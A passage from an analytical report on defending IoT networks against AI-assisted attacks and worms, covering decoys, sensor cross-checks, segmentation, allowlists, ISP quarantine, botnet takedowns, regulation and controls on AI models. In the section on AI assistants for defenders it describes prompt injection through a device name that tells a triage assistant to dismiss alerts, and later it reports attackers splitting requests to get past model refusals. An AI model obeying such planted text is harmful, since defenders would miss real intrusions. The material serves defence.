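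HoneyIoT was tested against real attackers who were looking for decoys, so the result is more convincing than most of the experiments with trained detectors. But those attackers didn't know about HoneyIoT specifically. An AI agent could request something that no recorded attacker had, or turn the camera and check whether the picture changes. A patient intruder could listen to the network first and approach only devices that exchange traffic with others. Decoys therefore work best against attackers in a hurry. They can fool AI-run attacks too, as shown by the agent whose instructions Symantec captured.

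### Evidence that is hard to forge together

An attacker's disguise usually covers only one kind of evidence, so it helps to check several. A hijacked camera can slow its traffic to look normal to the intrusion detection system, but it may also use more electricity, and an attacker inside the camera can't change what a separate meter records. For an industrial pump, the defender could compare network traffic with electricity use and water pressure.

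Suppose an attack shifts three independent measurements by two standard deviations each (invented figures). With a 1% false-alarm rate, the detection rates are:

| Evidence | Detection rate |
|---|---|
| One measurement | 37% |
| All three combined | 87% |
| All three combined, after the attacker makes one look normal | 49% |
| All three combined, after the attacker makes all of them look normal | 1% |

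Even when the attacker disguises the traffic perfectly (third row), the combined test catches more attacks than a single undisguised measurement would. Combining the measurements into one score also avoids extra false alarms. If each measurement had its own alarm with a 1% false-alarm rate, the total false-alarm rate would be nearly 3%.

This gain depends on the measurements being independent. A hot day can raise both a device's temperature and its power use, so those two measurements help less than two unrelated ones. If all three readings pass through the same gateway, an attacker who controls the gateway can falsify them together. Dong and Teixeira point out that some sensors are harder for attackers to reach than others, and defenders should protect those first. The proof that an attacker can do unlimited hidden harm to an unstable machine assumes that the attacker controls every sensor,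 so it doesn't apply if even one is out of reach.

A separate power meter may cost more than a cheap camera, so it makes sense mainly for equipment that can injure people or stop a factory. It also does little to detect spying, because sending one stolen picture uses hardly any electricity.

### AI assistants for defenders

Defenders can also use language models to sort alerts, look up what a device normally does, or search old records for an intruder nobody noticed. In the earlier example, a detector raised 99 real and 1,000 false alerts a day. If a language model dismissed 90% of the false alerts but also 5% of the real ones (both percentages are invented), analysts would receive about 94 real alerts and 100 false ones a day. The share of real alerts would rise from 9% to 48%.

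Those figures don't account for an attacker who targets the assistant. The assistant has to read device names, web requests and error messages, and the attacker may have written some of them. A hijacked camera could report a name containing an instruction to treat alerts about the camera as part of an approved test. An ordinary trained detector doesn't follow written instructions, so the assistant adds a new weakness to the network.

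The tests of AI agents described above suggest that the most successful adaptive attacks might use planted text to get half of the real alerts dismissed. About 50 of the 99 would then reach an analyst. The agents in those tests did general office tasks and didn't handle security alerts, so the true dismissal rate could be higher or lower. An attacker outside the security operations centre can't see what the assistant decided, which makes it harder to improve the planted text.

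*Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* reports that many defences fail because they judge whether each piece of text looks suspicious, without checking that the agent is still doing the user's task. It also found that adversarial training was brittle when the training examples covered too few strategies, as with the traffic detectors above. A security team is probably safest letting the assistant rank alerts and add background information, but not close cases or unblock devices. An attacker who fools the assistant can then delay an investigation but not cancel it. But a busy team may never reach the bottom of the list, so it should also check a random sample of low-ranked alerts.

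### The methods compared

| Method | What it assumes | What researchers tested it on | Adaptive test? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training (Ahsan and Liu) | New disguises resemble those in training | Four detectors, one industrial IoT dataset | No, the main test used the same kind of altered message |
| Adversarially trained ensemble (Alatawi) | The models don't share weak points | Eight attack methods on altered feature values | No |
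| Layered ensemble (Soltani and colleagues) | The autoencoder catches what the classifiers miss | Two general network datasets | No, but some disguises came from a method not used in training |
| Filter for disguised flows (Debicha and colleagues) | Single features reveal the disguise | Two IoT datasets | No |
| Timing checks (Bunzel and Siwakoti) | The attacker changes only packet timing | Recorded traffic from real IoT devices | No |
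| Certified robustness (Li) | Changes stay within a limit, on chosen features | Three datasets, one of them IoT | Proof covers any attacker within the limit |
| Added signals | The attacker can't simulate the machine's response | Calculated example | No |
| Detector designed for the hardest attack (Dong and Teixeira) | Constant errors on some sensors of a simple machine | A heating system | Yes, for that type of attack |
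| Changing configurations (Feng and colleagues) | The anomaly detector can tell when a change has worked | Ten real devices, six malware samples | No, the malware didn't react |
| Decoy devices (Guan, Liu and colleagues) | The attacker can't tell decoys from real devices | Attackers on the public internet | Partly, since they checked for decoys |
| Combined evidence | The attacker can't falsify every measurement | Calculated example | Only a calculated response |
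| AI assistants | Text in the alerts can't redirect the assistant | General AI agents, not security assistants | Yes, with up to 50% of attacks succeeding |

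## What limits an attack that no detector sees?

To use an IoT device, an attacker has to find it, get in, install software, send it instructions, and then do harm or spread to other devices. Many defences block one of these steps for everybody, without judging who is an attacker. They can therefore stop an attack that looks normal to a detector, and an AI agent can't get past them by making its traffic look more ordinary.

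### Closing the usual ways in

| Measure on the device | Step it blocks | What still gets through |
|---|---|---|
| A different random password for every device | Guessing the password | Software flaws and stolen passwords |
| Fewer services open to the network | Reaching the device | Attacks on the services it needs |
| Automatic updates | Exploiting a published flaw | Flaws the maker hasn't fixed |
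| Signed updates | Installing fake firmware | Malware that the maker or a supplier put there |
| Longer support | Exploiting flaws found in old devices | Flaws found after support ends |

A signed update carries a code that only someone with the maker's secret key can produce. The device checks the code and rejects the update if it doesn't match.

AI gives an attacker very little help in guessing a random password, because the password has no pattern. Eight random lower-case letters and digits allow 36⁸, or about 2.8 trillion, combinations. TuxBot's list of 1,496 guesses would have about a one in two billion chance of including the right one. An agent could still steal the password from a computer where somebody had saved it.

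Current botnets mostly break in by old methods. SC Media's *New Tengu botnet uses hardware watchdog for advanced persistence* (2026) reports that Tengu, a descendant of Mirai, spreads by guessing passwords for Telnet, an outdated remote-login service. Another new variant, tuxnokill, exploits a flaw in D-Link routers that had been public for a year before anyone was seen exploiting it. Help Net Security's *New Mirai variants target routers and DVRs in parallel campaigns* suggests that tuxnokill's developer may have written it without AI, since the code contains the message "AI.NEEDS.TO.DIE". A third, Nexcorium, still includes an exploit for a Huawei flaw catalogued in 2017.

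The security expert Bruce Schneier argues that many such devices can't be fixed. He says in Scripps News' *AI could soon spread through cheap smart devices, Anthropic warns* that the way to patch a home router is to throw it away and buy a new one. That is an exaggeration, because many routers receive updates, but it is true of devices that their makers no longer support, which the network then has to protect.

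### Separating devices from each other

Segmentation divides a network into parts and lets traffic pass between them only where a rule allows it. A simple version at home is to put the cameras and television boxes on the guest Wi-Fi and the laptops on the main one. This blocks an attacker from moving from one hijacked device to the next.

Dividing a network into segments limits an attack's spread because each infected device can reach fewer others. Suppose an infected device takes over 5% (an invented figure) of the devices it can reach before somebody cleans it. On an undivided network of 100 devices, it infects 99 × 5%, or about five others, and each of those can do the same. If the owner divides the network into ten segments of ten, it can reach only nine others and infects 9 × 5%, or 0.45 on average. An outbreak soon dies out when each device infects fewer than one other on average. In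 the 33-machine test by Guan and colleagues, every machine could reach all the others, so the test did not show how their worm would spread on a divided network.

Segmentation fails where something connects the segments, such as a management server that can log in to every device. Its protection also depends on where the attacker starts. Kimwolf enters a home through proxy software running on a device there. If that device is a phone on the main Wi-Fi, Kimwolf can't reach a television box on a properly separated guest network, but it may be able to if the device is another box on the guest network.

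### Listing what a device may contact

A stricter method is to list the connections a device needs and block all others. The Manufacturer Usage Description (MUD) standard, RFC 8520, lets the device's manufacturer write this list. When the device joins a network, it gives the gateway a web address. The gateway downloads the list from that address and turns it into filtering rules.

*Closing the Loop* (Korkmaz, Bicakci and Uzunay, 2026) points out that few owners can use MUD, because most makers don't publish the files. An owner can instead record a device's normal traffic and use it to build a list of allowed connections. But if the device was already infected, the list may permit the attacker's connections too. A list also offers little protection for a television box with dozens of apps, because the box needs to reach so many servers, whereas a thermostat may need only one.

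Take a camera that may contact only its maker's server, on a network where no other device may open a connection to it. An attacker has nevertheless hijacked it, perhaps before the owner set up the list:

| What the attacker wants to do | Result |
|---|---|
| Search the internet for more devices | Blocked |
| Send the camera orders from a separate control server | Blocked |
| Flood a website | Blocked, unless the target is the maker's server |
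| Break into a laptop in the same house | Blocked if local traffic passes through the gateway |
| Watch the video | Possible with the owner's password for the maker's service |
| Freeze, fake or switch off the picture | Possible |

The camera is now almost useless in a botnet, but a burglar or a spy can still use it. The condition about local traffic matters because many home routers don't filter traffic between devices on the same Wi-Fi.

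The list also fails if an attacker breaks into the maker's server, because the attacker can then send commands to the hijacked device over the permitted connection. If the maker rents space from a large cloud company and the list permits all of that company's addresses, an attacker can rent a machine there and send commands from it. And if the hijacked device is the router that enforces the list, the attacker can delete the list.

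Such a list would still block much of the traffic that the AI worms in the laboratory tests needed. The copies of Guan and colleagues' worm on small machines had to query a model elsewhere, and Anthropic's 15 TV boxes had to exchange data for every token. Neither kind of traffic is on the list, so the gateway would block both without having to recognise them as AI.

### Blocking automatically

Automatic blocking needs a detector, so it cannot stop an attack that raises no alert. But it can remove the delay between the alert and the response, which matters when agents can complete ten attacks on a router in less than four minutes. Tolay has proposed a gateway that blocks attacks automatically but has not built it. Two other teams have measured working systems.

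Ganiuly, Bolatbek and Smaiyl (2026), in *A Secure Edge Gateway Architecture for Wi-Fi-Enabled IoT*, placed a Raspberry Pi gateway between the Wi-Fi and the rest of a real office network with about 70 devices, 28 of them IoT. During the ten-day trial, they impersonated devices, forced devices off the Wi-Fi and set up a fake copy of the network. The gateway recognised 96% to 97% of the attacks and prevented 84% to 89%, responding in 1.2 to 1.5 seconds on average. Its false-alarm rate was 2.1% to 2.6%. All the attacks came from an outside laptop, so the trial didn't cover the harder case of a hijacked camera with a legitimate connection.

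Korkmaz and colleagues tested a harsher response on a single motion sensor. When their detector raises an alert, the system disconnects the device and cancels its digital certificate, so the device can't rejoin until an operator restores it. Disconnection took 336 milliseconds on average in four trials, not counting the time before the alert. The detector produces one score a minute and needs three suspicious scores in a row, so the alert comes roughly two to four minutes after an attack begins, which could be long enough for a fast agent to finish.

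The detector wrongly flagged 2.92% of the scores from normal traffic. If these errors were independent, three in a row would occur about once a month per device, and a site with 500 devices would wrongly cut off about 18 devices a day. The real number could well be higher, because each score covers four minutes of traffic and one unusual minute can affect several scores.

The tests also revealed a more serious problem, which Korkmaz and colleagues don't discuss in their results. The system disconnected a healthy sensor because another machine was attacking it or misusing its address. One packet a second was enough to cause this. An attacker who knew about such a system could use it to disconnect smoke alarms or door sensors.

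Tolay's proposed safeguards would reduce the damage by making every block expire after a set time and leaving decisions about critical devices to an administrator. They would also give a real attacker more time, so the right balance depends on the device.

### Quarantine by the internet provider

Households rarely have anyone to respond to an alert, but their internet provider can respond by quarantining them. The provider restricts an infected customer to a short list of approved websites and redirects the customer's browser to clean-up instructions. According to TechRadar, Anthropic recommends quarantine against AI worms because of the experience with the Mirai botnet.

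Çetin, Gañán and colleagues (2019) measured the effect of quarantine in *Cleaning Up the Internet of Evil Things*, a study of 220 customers with Mirai infections, conducted with a medium-sized provider. Among quarantined customers, 92% of infections disappeared within 14 days. Between 58% and 74% also disappeared among customers who received no notice, so quarantine accounts for only part of the 92%. Sending only an email had no observable effect.

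Mirai was unusually easy to remove. It existed only in a device's memory, so restarting the device deleted it, which may explain many of the spontaneous recoveries. Newer botnets are harder to remove. SC Media reports that if someone stops Tengu's main process, the device restarts and Tengu's other components bring the malware back. Nexcorium has four ways to survive a restart. Clean-up rates are therefore probably lower for the botnets of 2026 than they were in the Mirai period.

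The provider also has to know which customers are infected. Even if nothing looked wrong inside the home, it can learn this from the target of a flood, who often sees the addresses the traffic came from. This doesn't work for a camera that only spies on its owner.

### What takedowns achieve

Police and technology companies can also attack the botnet's control servers. On 19 March 2026, authorities in the US, Canada and Germany acted against four botnets, Aisuru, Kimwolf, JackSkid and Mossad, which together had infected more than three million devices. KrebsOnSecurity's *Feds Disrupt IoT Botnets Behind Huge DDoS Attacks* (2026) reports that US investigators seized internet domains and virtual servers. This stops infected devices from receiving orders, but it doesn't repair them.

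Kimwolf's operators were already abandoning the system that the March operation hit. Unit 42 found that after two takedowns in December 2025, a server with a new security key appeared on 18 December, and 21 more with the same key followed within about six weeks. By 3 February, version 7 was in circulation. According to *Boîtiers Android TV*, an article on the French technology site Clubic, the main change was in how the botnet finds its control server. Older botnets use an ordinary domain name, which investigators can seize through the company that registered it. Version 7 instead looks up the address in a directory on the Ethereum blockchain, where no company can delete the entry.

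Dysphoria, another botnet, has 200,000 devices and uses the same method. *Open Directory Exposes Moobot Source Code and Ongoing Activity* (Lake, 2026) reports that Moobot was still active in August 2026 despite a court-authorised disruption in 2024.

CNews' *Ликвидация ботнетов Aisuru и Kimwolf не позволила улучшить ситуацию с DDoS-атаками* (June 2026) reported that the March takedown of the Aisuru and Kimwolf botnets had not improved the DDoS situation in Russia. The report draws on StormWall, which sells DDoS protection. Other groups had copied Kimwolf's way of spreading and were competing for the same devices, so continued attacks don't prove that the same botnets recovered, though the difference hardly matters to a victim.

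Takedowns still force operators to spend time and money, and arrests can remove skilled people. Clubic reported that Canadian police arrested Kimwolf's suspected leader in May. But an AI worm that ran its own models on hijacked machines would have no central point to shut off, according to an Anthropic blog post quoted by The Korea Times. Investigators would have to clean the hijacked machines or cut the connections between them.

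### The law in December 2026

Owners can't add most of the protections in the first table to a device they have already bought, so several governments now regulate the makers. The UK's Product Security and Telecommunications Infrastructure Act, which has applied since April 2024, bans easily guessable default passwords on consumer devices. It also requires makers to provide a way to report flaws and to state how long they will supply security updates. The Act sets no minimum period, so a maker can comply by promising updates for only a short time. Devices sold before the rules began can keep their old passwords.

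The EU's Cyber Resilience Act goes much further, but most of it doesn't apply yet. Since 11 September 2026, makers have had to send an early warning within 24 hours of learning that attackers are exploiting a flaw in one of their products, and a fuller report within 72 hours. The Brussels Times' *EU mandates rapid disclosure of cyber vulnerabilities in digital products* notes that this includes products already on the market. The main duties begin on 11 December 2027, when makers will have to design products with secure default settings and deal with flaws for at least five years, or for the product's expected life if that is shorter, according to Mondaq's *The EU Cyber Resilience Act's Vulnerability And Incident Reporting Requirements*. Medical devices and motor vehicles are among the exemptions.

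The Act's main duties don't apply to products placed on the market before that date unless somebody substantially modifies them, as Mondaq's *EU Cyber Resilience Act Incident Reporting Requirements Now Apply To Manufacturers* explains. The maker of an old camera must still report that criminals are exploiting it and inform the affected users, but the Act doesn't require a fix. A television bought in November 2027 could stay in use until 2035 without any right to updates under the Act.

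The US has chosen a voluntary label, the Cyber Trust Mark, for consumer devices that meet a security standard. The programme began in 2023, but no standard is final yet. The Legal 500's *FCC Moves To Implement IoT Labeling Cyber Trust Mark Program* (2026) reports that the programme's first lead organisation withdrew in December 2025 and that the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) appointed another in April 2026. The FCC now aims to have labels on products in 2027. Geller's *FCC to propose regulations for Cyber Trust Mark IoT labeling program* (2026) reports that in late November the FCC was still seeking comments on the label's design, renewals and checks on products already in shops.

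A label could help careful buyers, who now have few ways to tell a safe device from an unsafe one, but it doesn't stop anyone from selling an unlabelled television box for $55. It also excludes industrial equipment and any device that doesn't emit radio signals, such as a camera connected only by cable.

### Controls on the AI models

AI companies can act earlier, while the attacker is still preparing. They can train a model to refuse harmful requests, search conversations for misuse and close accounts. The companies see evidence that the victim never does, because the attacker has to tell the model what to do. Refusals have had some effect. Gemini refused to write a self-spreading program for the criminal who used it to run his botnet, and refusals caused seven of the 13 failures in the VEXAIoT tests.

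A determined attacker can often get around these controls. In the espionage campaign of September 2025, the attackers split their work into small requests that each looked harmless, according to an analysis in Homeland Security News Wire. The model couldn't connect the requests because it kept no memory between sessions. A company that compares many sessions is more likely to see the pattern, but the attacker can then spread the work over several accounts or several companies' models.

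None of this applies to an attacker who runs an open-weight model. The developer has no account to close and can't see the conversations. Safeguards built into the model are easy to remove, and if the developer releases a safer version, the attacker can keep using the old one.

Hardware still limits such an attack. GLM-5.2, which directed the spread in Anthropic's test, has 744 billion parameters and needs a powerful server. If an attacker rents that server, the hosting company can switch it off. Tom's Hardware reports that none of the other open-weight models in the test could complete the job without GLM-5.2's direction, even though they could query a larger model for help. This limit would disappear if much smaller models became capable of directing the spread.

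Schneier told Scripps News that AI developers should be liable for harm, like the makers of any other product, and that proposals aimed at device makers and internet providers let AI developers avoid responsibility. Liability wouldn't help recall a model that people had already downloaded, but it would give developers a reason to test the next one more thoroughly before release.

### Is old security practice enough?

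Michael Bailey, the Mirai researcher, believes the right response to AI worms is much like what security specialists have done for years: install updates, isolate devices and use good passwords. He told Engadget that even misbehaving agents would struggle against well-protected devices. Schneier partly agrees. He doesn't consider the risk new, but says AI brings unprecedented speed and scale.

The analysts in Homeland Security News Wire argue that once attackers can automate reconnaissance and break-ins, no company or government can keep up alone, so defenders have to share information and act together. Guan and colleagues argue more specifically that patching one set of flaws wouldn't stop a worm like theirs.

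Bailey has the better argument about passwords, closed services, segments and permitted connections. A blocked connection stays blocked however often the attacker tries it. An adaptable agent will find a forgotten gap sooner than Mirai would have, which is a reason to apply these measures more thoroughly rather than replace them.

Updates are different, because they are a race. The flaw that tuxnokill exploits was public for a year before attackers were seen using it. Guan and colleagues' worm, by contrast, exploited flaws that were at most a few months old. Google's exploit_agent begins work when an update comes out, so the fix itself alerts the attacker. Suppose half of the remaining vulnerable devices receive an update in each period (the periods are invented):

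| Half of the remaining devices are updated every | Still vulnerable after 3 days | Still vulnerable after a year |
|---|---|---|
| Day | 12.5% | almost none |
| 30 days | 93% | 0.02% |
| Never | 100% | 100% |

An owner who took a month to install updates used to be fairly safe from an attacker who took a year to exploit the flaws they fixed. That owner is hardly better off than someone who never updates if the attacker needs only three days. Installing updates automatically within a day would restore most of the protection, though a maker that rushes out a faulty update can disable its own devices.

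AI's speed therefore adds more risk to well-run networks that update slowly than to the cheapest devices. A television box that never receives updates is as vulnerable after a year as it was after three days, and Kimwolf's operators hijacked more than a million such boxes without needing an AI agent.
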